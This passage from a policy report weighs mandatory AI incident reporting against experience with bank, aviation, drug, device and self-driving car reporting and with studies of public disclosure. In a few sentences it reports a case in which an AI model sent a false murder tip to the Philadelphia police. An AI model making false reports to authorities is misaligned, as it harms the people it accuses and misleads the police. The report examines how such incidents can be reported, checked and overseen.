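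The fine determines which of these happens. Say that a report costs the bank $100 and that the government uncovers the truth about 1% of unreported transfers. Among the 892 transfers that the bank did not flag, one is criminal, so the chance of a fine for not reporting any particular one is about one in 89,200. Reporting every transfer therefore saves the bank money only if the fine is above about $8.9 million. The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $10 per transfer, the bank will monitor transfers and report what it flags only if the fine is at least about $231,000. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Takáts's equations.

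In the model, the government catches no more criminals when banks report everything than when they report nothing, even though the banks have paid for the monitoring and paperwork. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate serious crimes harder, which makes a fine more likely, so a smaller fine is enough to make a bank behave the same way.

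Takáts found that US data fitted this account. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network fined institutions $0.1 million in 2002 for failing to file reports, and $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 the network complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, even when they suspected nothing. The evidence is suggestive, but prosecutions can also fall because prosecutors have other priorities.

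Later evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks later filed more reports, including more high-quality ones. The increase came from inspections that led to formal action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. The researchers did not have enough data to separate the effects of these actions, so very large fines could still cause the problem that Takáts describes.

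Gara and colleagues also cite Unger and van Waarden's comparison of the Netherlands and the United States. After both countries gave banks more discretion over what to report, the reports became more informative only in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied more on educating banks than on harsh sanctions.

An AI developer that could be fined for leaving out an incident, but not for reporting trivial ones, would have the same reason as the banks to report everything. Near misses are so numerous that including them would add to the excess of reports. But two of Takáts's assumptions fit AI less well. Banks in the model cannot tell the government how suspicious a transfer looked, while an AI developer can attach its logs and estimate how severe the incident was. The model also assumes that nobody can check later what a bank knew at the time, but an AI regulator could sometimes check this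 in the developer's records.

Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report to discourage weak ones. But a fee would work poorly for near misses, because companies already have little to gain from reporting them.

### Checking what companies leave out

Finding the incidents that companies left out is harder for an agency than handling too many reports. Guha and colleagues say that detecting omissions and false statements takes auditors or whistleblowers inside the company, and that regulators who want accurate disclosures often end up using the stricter methods that disclosure was supposed to replace. They add that an agency could skip verification, but that it would then be unclear how useful the disclosures are.

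Food labels in the United States are an example of disclosure with little checking. The FDA gave up random sampling of food products, and in 1994 Congress's audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. A laboratory can still buy a packet of biscuits and measure the sugar, but nobody can run a similar test for an AI incident that happened inside a company and left no trace outside.

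The federal inventory of AI uses under Executive Order 13960 had the same weakness. At best half of the relevant agencies complied, and large agencies found it easier than small ones. The results were poor even though federal agencies do not compete for customers and so had less reason than companies to hide anything. Outsiders could tell that a face-scanning system at Customs and Border Protection was missing from the inventory because an earlier Stanford study had described it. AI regulators will rarely have a second list of incidents to compare with the one companies give them.

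A legal power to demand information helps only partly. Under the CIRCIA proposal, CISA could compel a company to hand over information if it suspected the company of not reporting an incident, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. But the agency would first need a reason for suspicion. The false murder tip, for instance, gave the Philadelphia police no sign that Anthropic was involved.

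Guha and colleagues cite two accounting studies with rather different results on whether disclosure works without enforcement. In one, Christensen, Hail and Leuz looked at countries that required companies to adopt international accounting standards, and found benefits mainly in those that strengthened enforcement at the same time. This could mean that disclosure needs enforcement, or that better enforcement produced most of the benefits by itself. Under either explanation, an agency that collects reports without checking them may see little benefit.

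Honigsberg, who co-wrote the article with Guha, studied hedge funds and found that mandatory disclosure brought benefits even without regulatory enforcement. The funds changed their internal governance, which made their reports more accurate. But their investors were sophisticated, and could presumably read the filings critically and ask awkward questions. Confidential AI incident reports have no such readers outside the regulator, so enforcement seems to matter more for them. The Italian bank inspections also suggest that companies report better when someone checks.

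### Finding causes and acting on them

Even a complete set of reports does not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the number of reported incidents depends on how often systems fail, how much people use them, and how likely people are to notice and report failures. If reports of a fault double in a year while use of the product triples, reports per use have fallen by a third, but an agency that sees only the reports would conclude that the fault had become more common.

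To calculate a rate, the agency needs to know how much people use each system. For self-driving cars, the obvious measure is miles driven, but general-purpose models have no equally good one. The agency could ask developers for the number of tasks their agents attempt, though a task can be anything from a web search to a week of programming.

Abraham and colleagues tried to use statistical models to correct for how much a technology is used, reporting delays and media attention, but judged the models inadequate on their own. They recommend that expert panels use the statistics to judge a problem's phase, such as still rare, spreading quickly, or common but under control. This is less precise than a risk estimate, but it may be enough to decide whether to keep watching or intervene. The agency therefore needs people who know the particular technology, because specialists in self-driving cars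 may be of little help with fraud that uses faked videos.

Finding the cause of a single incident can be hard too. An agent combines tools and data as it works, so the conditions that led to a failure may never have existed during testing. Pustozerova and colleagues list how to tell whether a weakness in one system also exists in others as an open research question. An agency has to answer that question before it can decide whether to warn one company or all of them.

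Some actions require stronger evidence than others. CISA can use a report to warn likely targets of an attack even if parts of the account are uncertain. To penalise a company, an agency may need records that a court would accept. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that companies have to plan for such records when they build an AI agent, because they may not be able to reconstruct the evidence afterwards.

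### Ways to reduce the work

An agency can cut the number of reports by setting a narrow threshold, such as death, serious injury or a specified financial loss, but it loses reports of most near misses and of harmful events that do not fit the definition. A clear threshold also makes it easier for people to stay below it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals split large deposits into smaller ones. US authorities added the suspicious activity report in 1996 for this reason and deliberately left "suspicious" vague. A developer cannot split an incident so easily, but it might describe a loss of control as an ordinary bug.

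Standard forms make reports easier to sort and compare. In November 2026 CISA introduced a new form for recording whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and for describing what the attacker did using a shared framework called MITRE ATT&CK. Mascellino reported that CISA hopes this will help it connect events that would otherwise look unrelated. But fixed categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". If the agency keeps updating the categories, comparing one year with the next becomes harder.

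Under the CIRCIA proposal, a company would file an initial report, send further reports until it has fully resolved the incident, and keep the evidence for two years, according to JD Supra's *Navigating Profound Change*. Wei and Heim also suggest staged reports for severe events. The agency gets an earlier warning, but it has to act on a first account that may be wrong and then match each later report to it. The company has to keep writing updates while its engineers are still fixing the problem.

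Software can do some of the sorting. Abraham and colleagues, for example, used a tool based on a language model to classify 1,200 incidents from a public database by cause and type of harm. Software does this much faster than a person, but it may give a new kind of failure low priority because the failure resembles nothing in earlier reports. Companies' own monitoring has a similar gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An agency could have staff read a random sample of the reports that its software ranked as low priority, though this would use up some of the time the software saved.

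## What have reporting duties achieved in aviation, medicine and automated driving?

Agencies in aviation, medicine and automated driving have collected mandatory incident reports for years, so their experience gives some idea of what an AI regulator could gain. In all three fields, reports have exposed particular faults that were then fixed. It is much harder to tell whether reporting reduced the total number of accidents or injuries.

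### Aviation: compulsory accident reports and a confidential scheme for near misses

In the United States, aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of an accident or any of several listed serious incidents, such as a flight control failure, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The eCFR's *Reports and statements to be filed* gives operators 10 days to file a written report after an accident, but requires one after an incident only if an official asks. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim think the industry has been more willing to cooperate because of this independence and because the NTSB lets outside experts and companies take part in investigations.

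Reporting duties mostly begin after something has gone badly wrong. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to Hooey's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2021). Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United had shared the information with its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

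The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA asked NASA to run it because NASA neither investigates accidents nor punishes pilots. Since April 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others have been able to send NASA confidential reports of hazards and near misses.

The FAA also offers limited immunity to people who report, under conditions listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days, and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and events that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify, so the immunity doesn't cover accidents that the operator must report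 to the NTSB.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. Hooey says the analysts all have at least 10 years' experience in flying, air traffic control, dispatch or maintenance. They may phone the person who wrote the report, and they combine different people's accounts of the same event. NASA then removes the identifying details and destroys the original. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert an organisation that can fix it, such as an airport or a publisher of charts, but it cannot order anyone to act.

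ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in the whole of 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. Based on NASA's figures, it issued roughly one alert for every 600 reports between 2014 and 2023. Many of the other reports may still be useful, because they go into a public database that researchers can search. But an AI agency that collected near misses on this scale might have to read hundreds of reports for each urgent warning.

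NASA's *40 Years of Safer Aviation Through Reporting* traces one safety change from start to finish.

1. Pilots told ASRS that sunlight reflected from a large solar power plant in the southwestern United States was temporarily blinding them.
2. NASA issued an alert.
3. Aviation charts began to mark the plant so that pilots could avoid flying over it.
4. The plant changed how it operated some of its mirrors to reduce the glare.

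The pilots could report the problem without establishing who was at fault or waiting for a crash. In another case, a pilot reported that an aircraft's wings had oscillated in light turbulence after the owner fitted winglets, the upturned tips that reduce drag. The FAA searched for similar events, found about 40, and began a formal review of the risk. Hooey also describes smaller corrections, such as an arrival chart that gave an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 3,000. NASA's alert led the publisher to correct it.

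### How Europe combines the two kinds of report

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and ground staff must report specified types of event, including some near misses, within 72 hours. They normally report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to inform the authority. Employers and governments must also run voluntary channels for events outside the compulsory list and for hazards that have not yet caused an event.

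The law uses a principle called "just culture" to protect people who report. Employers and authorities should not punish staff for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but can still act on gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Authorities must keep identities confidential and use the reports only for safety.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that annual reports to the central European database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. Growing air traffic would have produced some of the increase, but the total was well above the number the evaluators had forecast if there were no Regulation. Reports also became about 10% more complete, measured by how many of the required fields people filled in.

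Nobody knows how many events still go unreported. In the evaluation's survey, 45 of 71 respondents thought that the system collected all events that endangered safety, and national authorities were more positive than the industry. Wei and Heim cite a better measure for one narrow category, a study which estimated that people report 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States. At least 10 other reporting systems supplemented the main one. The rate may be lower for events such as misunderstood clearances, which may not leave physical evidence as bird strikes often do.

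The European system cost national authorities about €7.7 million a year, or roughly €26 per report. This is far below the $5,700 per report implied by CISA's estimate for cyber incidents, but the two figures cover different costs. The European figure counts only what the Regulation added to reporting systems that countries already had.

Collection of reports improved, but the evaluators found no apparent improvement in analysis or follow-up. At a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after they reached the authorities. Fewer than half the participants said they had made preventive or corrective changes because of an analysis, although nearly all used the analyses for other purposes, such as training. National authorities complained that the law's detailed requirements for collecting and storing reports left their staff little time to analyse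 them.

Legal protection was also uneven. The European Commission found that 11 member states had not named a body to enforce the just culture rules, and began legal action against them. Only four of 31 participants at an industry workshop knew that their country had such a body. An AI law that promises to protect people who report could run into the same problem, since engineers are unlikely to rely on a body they have not heard of.

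### Why falling accident rates do not prove that reporting works

Flying has become safer as reporting has grown. The fatal accident rate fell by nearly 40%, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to International Air Transport Association figures in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*. Reporting may have contributed, but so may better aircraft, navigation, training and maintenance.

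The TWA crash shows why the causes are hard to separate. It led to ASRS, but it also led the FAA to require equipment on large airliners that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. If fewer aircraft later flew into mountains, either measure could explain it. By 2016, ASRS was one of 185 information sources that the FAA and the aviation community used to manage risk. NASA itself calls the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

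The European evaluators used data from 2009 to 2015 to forecast what would have happened without the Regulation, then compared the forecast with what did happen. This worked reasonably well for the number of reports, but not for accidents. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the Regulation began to apply in November 2015, but it had been falling since 2014. Many companies also already had to run safety management systems that covered some of the same work.

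The evaluation says that "no firm conclusions" are possible about whether the Regulation reduced accidents, but also concludes that it contributed "to some extent". It estimates that the benefits were 1.14 times the costs, so the Regulation would have cost more than it saved if the true benefits were 13% lower. That margin seems too narrow to rely on, given how uncertain the effect on accidents is.

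Short-term changes are even less informative, because a few crashes can dominate the figures. AIN (2026) reports that airliner accidents worldwide fell from 140 in 2024 to 101 in 2025, while deaths rose sharply.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. ASRS reports fell by 39% in 2020 because the pandemic grounded many flights. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, considers that a large number of reports can be a sign of a good safety culture, since people are pointing out risks.

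### Medicine: companies must report, but most doctors do not have to

In the United States, a drug company must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning of a serious side effect that is not on the drug's label. Makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The malfunction rule makes reporting near misses compulsory, since it applies even if no patient was hurt. Hospitals must also report deaths involving devices. Doctors and patients can report to the FDA voluntarily through its MedWatch programme.

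Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are required to report, supply 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. But a manufacturer can report only what it hears about. If a doctor sees a side effect and tells nobody, the regulator never learns of it, even though the company has broken no rule. Mandatory reporting therefore depends heavily on voluntary reports from the people who see the harm.

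The FDA publishes much of what it receives but keeps the identities of patients and voluntary reporters confidential. A company can report a side effect without admitting that its drug caused it. This lets companies report before they know the cause, but it also means that a report alone is weak evidence that the drug was responsible.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) measured how many side effects voluntary reporting systems miss. It reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with side effects found in other ways, such as by checking patients' records. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The median under-reporting rate in general practice was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious ones.

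The share of side effects that went unreported also varied, from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies. If an agency receives 1,000 reports about a drug, the true number of side effects could be about 5,600 at the lower rate or 50,000 at the higher one. The agency therefore cannot safely conclude that one drug is more dangerous than another just because the first has more reports.

A legal duty does not guarantee prompt reports either. In 2025, Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million reports from device manufacturers to the FDA. About 71% arrived within the required 30 days, and about 9% arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event. Many of the others had missing or invalid dates. The study covered only reports the FDA received, so it does not measure how many reports companies never sent.

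### One drug that reports caught, and one that they missed

Reporting worked, though slowly, in the case of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that Bayer sold in the United States as Baycol. Bayer withdrew it in August 2001, after the FDA had received reports of 31 US deaths from rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle. Twelve of those who died had also been taking gemfibrozil, another drug that affects cholesterol. Rhabdomyolysis is rare, so a cluster of cases among people on the same drug was a strong warning.

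Psaty and colleagues, who studied Bayer's internal documents, reported in 2004 that the company had learned of several cases involving the two drugs within about 100 days of the US launch. More than 18 months passed before the label told doctors not to prescribe them together, which was too late for some patients.

Individual reports are also a poor way to discover that a drug raises the risk of a common illness. Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in September 2004, after a clinical trial found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Many of the patients were older people with arthritis, some of whom would have had heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

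AI incidents may divide in a similar way. A single report of a model submitting a false murder tip is informative because the behavior is so strange. A model that makes slightly more mistakes in medical advice than its predecessor could do more harm, but each mistake would look ordinary. Incident reports will probably miss that kind of problem, so finding it takes a controlled comparison.

### Automated driving: what the US crash-reporting order requires

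In June 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting. The order required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which can drive a car themselves, and advanced driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. NHTSA used its existing power to demand information about possible safety defects, so it did not need a new law.

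A crash counted if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The original order required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them and to send an update after 10 days. Companies reported less serious crashes involving automated driving systems once a month.

NHTSA's third amendment to the order, which took effect in June 2025, extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also dropped the duty to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing, and set a reporting threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes involving automated driving systems. These changes reduced paperwork but make it harder to compare the number of crashes before and after June 2025.

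The order requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA, which publishes much of the data. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some details, including the written account of the crash, as confidential business information. Tesla has done this for its written accounts, so outsiders can see that a crash happened and how severe it was, but often not what the car did.

### What the crash counts can and cannot show

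NHTSA's first published data covered July 2021 to mid-May 2022. Companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas. They also reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, 62 of them in Waymo's vehicles. Tesla had many cars on the road with its driver-assistance system, and those cars could send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often learned of a crash only when a customer complained. Tesla's large share therefore does not show that its system was the most dangerous.

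The order does not require companies to report how many miles their systems have driven, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates from the reports alone. If one company has 100 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 50 in one million, the first has twice as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which helps researchers study its cars, but other companies can keep theirs private. NHTSA could have asked every company for its mileage.

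Some reports also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Such a delay may hinder a regulator trying to spot a new fault as much as a missing report would.

The order's specific triggers at least leave companies less room for argument than a vague duty would. According to Wei and Heim, when NHTSA required car manufacturers to hand over documents about safety defects without making clear what that covered, manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered in confusing language, or said the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for the problems NHTSA had identified.

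### Investigations that began with crash reports

Crash reports have led to several investigations. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports, filed under the order, of crashes in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility. In each crash the car had been using the system Tesla calls Full Self-Driving, and one killed a pedestrian. Four reports were too few to establish a crash rate, but they were enough for NHTSA to ask whether the system could detect when its cameras were no longer working well.

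In May 2024 the agency opened an investigation into Waymo after 22 reports of crashes and possible traffic violations. Some of the vehicles had hit gates, chains or other objects that a careful driver would probably have avoided. A year later, Waymo filed a recall of 1,212 vehicles to record a software fix it had already made. This is about as close as the scheme comes to the solar plant example in aviation, because the reports showed a recognisable pattern, the regulator investigated and the company made a specific repair.

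But the order covers crashes, so it misses most near misses. A media report, not a crash report, led NHTSA to begin investigating in October 2025 how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses. Such behaviour can be dangerous even when no child is hit. Blocking a fire engine can also do serious harm without a collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

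Driver-assistance products can also come from companies that do not make cars. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai and its driver-assistance software, openpilot, over five crashes. According to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026), the crashes killed three people and injured 11, and all five were into stopped vehicles.

Five years after the order, the US government is also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). This sequence fits the argument that a reporting duty is easier to set up than a safety standard. It also suggests that officials did not think reporting was enough on its own.

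### What happened when Cruise filed an incomplete report

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its early reports to NHTSA.

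Cruise later paid three penalties:

- $1.5 million to NHTSA, under a September 2024 agreement that also required the company to report in more detail;
- a $500,000 criminal fine, after it admitted in November 2024 to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation;
- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, for withholding information about the crash.

The total of about $2.1 million was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on Cruise. A more serious consequence was that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. The department had learned about the dragging from another government agency, and only then obtained the full video from Cruise.

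This case is evidence that regulators can enforce a duty to report honestly, but the regulators in this case had several advantages that AI regulators may lack. The crash happened on a public street, a person was badly hurt, there was video, and more than one agency was asking questions. California could also take away a permit, a power that comes from licensing rather than disclosure. If a developer omitted a similar detail from a report about an internal test, there might be no witness to contradict it and no permit to suspend.

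### What the three fields share, and what AI development lacks

The reporting systems in all three fields are much better at finding specific, recognisable faults than at measuring how common a problem is. They also depend on somebody outside the system, such as an airport, a drug company or a regulator that can order a recall, to fix those faults. The table compares some of the conditions that help these systems with those in frontier AI.

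| Condition | Aviation | Medicine | Automated driving | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a compulsory report | Accidents and listed incidents | Serious harm and, for devices, dangerous malfunctions | Crashes with the system in use | Definitions differ from law to law |
| How to measure use | Flights | Prescriptions or devices sold | Miles, though the US order does not collect them | No agreed unit |
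| Who else may see the event | Controllers and other crews | Doctors and patients | Police, passengers and bystanders | Users, or nobody if it happens inside the company |
| Typical correction | A new chart, procedure or part | A warning, recall or withdrawal | A software recall | Retraining or extra safeguards, which may not fully work |

The strongest evidence that a reporting duty can reduce harm comes from another field, data security. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used this exemption to avoid reporting breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about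 data breaches fell by 13.1%. Researchers can estimate the effect of these laws by comparing states, but they can't make such a comparison within a single national aviation system.

Copying a successful scheme may not work, as rail, one of Wei and Heim's nine industries, shows. The US rail regulator modelled a confidential system for reporting near misses on ASRS, and NASA runs both. But only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Confidential forms and a neutral agency were evidently not enough to make it succeed. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in designing ASRS, and Wei and Heim consider the resulting support one reason for its success.

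They doubt that AI developers would give a voluntary scheme the same support. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data, which investigators may need to explain a failure. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions as partners, and the AI industry has almost none. The FAA's close relationship with airlines may also be a poor model, because a similar relationship in AI could give companies too much influence over their regulator.

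General-purpose AI also causes harm in more places than aircraft do. A model may give bad medical advice in one product and delete a company's files in another, and different people will notice each failure. Wei and Heim think pesticides may be a closer comparison. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies contribute information about pesticide injuries, because no single group sees them all.

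Even with good reports, AI investigators have fewer established methods and standards to rely on. There is no agreed way to classify incidents, and Wei and Heim found no standard methods for investigating them. In September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues wrote that there was still no reporting standard for security incidents involving AI agents. They add that people have not agreed on the purpose of the reports, which could be to document the incident, reproduce the failure or provide evidence for a court. Each purpose requires different records.

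Corrections are also less certain for AI than for aviation. When ASRS reports a wrong altitude on a chart, the publisher can correct it. Wei and Heim point out that AI safety failures are probabilistic and that developers cannot easily fix them in the model itself. The same model may behave well many times before it fails, so a developer might respond to an incident, test the new version 100 times and see no repeat, even though the fault still occurs once in every thousand attempts. The regulator would need later reports to find out whether the correction had worked.

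## Does making incidents public change what firms do?

In aviation, medicine and automated driving, most fixes happened because a regulator or the company itself acted on a report. Making reports public also lets other people put pressure on the company. Studies of mines, workplaces and data breaches suggest that this pressure can make companies more careful, but the effect depends on who sees the reports and what they can do in response.

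### When publicity works

Publicity changes what a company does only if people whose reactions matter to it see the information, understand it and can act on it. Customers can switch to a competitor, investors can sell their shares, insurers can raise premiums and neighbours can protest. The company also has to expect the reaction, and if it does, it may become more careful before it has anything to disclose.

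Restaurant hygiene scores meet these conditions well, because a diner can read a score in seconds and choose another restaurant nearby. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) cites a study by Jin and Leslie which found that publishing the scores led to better inspection results and less food-borne illness.

An AI incident report would be harder to use. Suppose a hospital reads that a model sent a false tip to the police. The hospital cannot easily tell whether the same fault would affect its own use of the model, and switching to another developer may mean rebuilding the hospital's software. If the other developer has disclosed nothing, the hospital cannot tell whether that developer has a safer model or is just less open.

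### Data breaches and identity theft

By the end of 2009, 45 US states had laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. States adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky and colleagues could compare states that had a law with states that did not. They counted the identity theft complaints that people in each state made to the Federal Trade Commission in each six-month period from 2002 to 2009. They tested whether complaints changed differently in states that had adopted a law, after allowing for national trends, lasting differences between states, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. In the published version, they estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

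They did not use the number of breaches as their measure because a notification law brings more breaches to light, so the count can rise even while security improves. A new AI incident law would probably have the same effect, so a rise in reports during its first years would be little help in judging whether developers had become more careful.

The comparison would be misleading if states had passed the laws because identity theft was getting worse, but Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. Chance seems to have played a large part. Joe Simitian co-introduced the first such law, in California, and attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and a news story on page three.

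The estimate has changed a lot between versions of the study, though. According to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, an early version covering 2002 to 2007 found a fall of just 2%. The researchers said at the time that they had no statistically significant evidence of any reduction. *Please read more carefully*, a post on Adam Shostack's blog, replied that the data might be too poor to reveal one. Later versions added two years of data but still relied on victims' complaints, and many victims never report the crime or learn how it happened. In one survey, 56% of victims did not know the cause.

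Even if the 6.1% figure is right, some of the drop in identity theft may have come from customers protecting themselves rather than from companies changing. A customer who receives a breach letter can freeze their credit file, which makes it harder for a thief to open an account in their name. A company may also improve its security to avoid having to send such letters. The study cannot separate these two effects. Few people could protect themselves in a similar way after reading about an AI incident, so an AI law would have to rely more on companies changing.

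Investors and customers do not seem to punish companies very hard for breaches. Romanosky and colleagues cite one study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but the effect did not last. In another, the sales of companies that had suffered a breach grew relative to other companies' over the following year.

Some of the benefit may come from telling regulators rather than the public. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari objects that legal scholars usually treat these laws as only informing consumers, when many also require companies to inform regulators or credit agencies. The fall in complaints that Kesari found came from laws that required a report to the state attorney general. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, a 2024 study of the same laws, says it is still far from settled whether they work.

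### Mine safety records

A study of American mines gives clearer evidence about the effect of publicity because the law it examined covered information that was already public. After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to include their safety violations in those reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must also file a notice within four business days.

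The mine safety regulator had been publishing violations on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and it listed violations by mine, so investors had to work out which mines belonged to which company. The new law put each company's total violations where investors were already looking.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 companies covered by the law with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. After the law took effect, violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13% at the covered companies' mines, relative to the others. Coal miners at the covered companies also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

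Anger over the disaster might have fallen mainly on large listed companies, which would produce a similar pattern even without the law. But Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups of mines had followed similar trends for the previous ten years. The groups had also reacted in the same way to a 2006 safety law that followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. These findings make the explanation less likely, although they can't rule it out.

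Investors did react to the filings. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially those that advertise socially responsible investment.

The main difficulty in applying the study to AI is that mine owners were disclosing what government inspectors had found, whereas a developer that has to publish the incidents it discovers itself could improve its record by looking less carefully. The study therefore supports publishing facts that somebody else has checked more than it supports publishing self-reports.

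### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began sending press releases to local news outlets and trade publications whenever the penalty for a workplace's violations passed a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cut-off are probably much alike, except that only those above it get a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this comparison to measure how the publicity affected other workplaces.

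After a press release, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's research, while a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. A press release therefore saves a lot of work for an agency with about 2,000 inspectors.

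But nearby employers improved their compliance and had fewer injuries only where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand changes, and that employers act first to avoid a costly dispute.

A miner or factory worker has a personal reason to read about a local accident and complain. AI engineers have almost no unions, but they may have some of the bargaining power a union would give them because they are hard to replace. However, AI incidents seldom hurt them, and the victims may be scattered across many countries, with no connection to one another or to the developer.

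### Toxic releases and the problem of self-reported improvement

The US Toxics Release Inventory is more like AI incident reporting because companies supply the figures. Since the late 1980s, companies that release more than a set amount of listed chemicals have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency what they released and how much, and the agency publishes the figures. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Hamilton, which found that the first publication lowered reporting companies' share prices by 0.3%, a loss of $4.1 million in market value for the average company. They also cite Konar and Cohen, who found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions the most.

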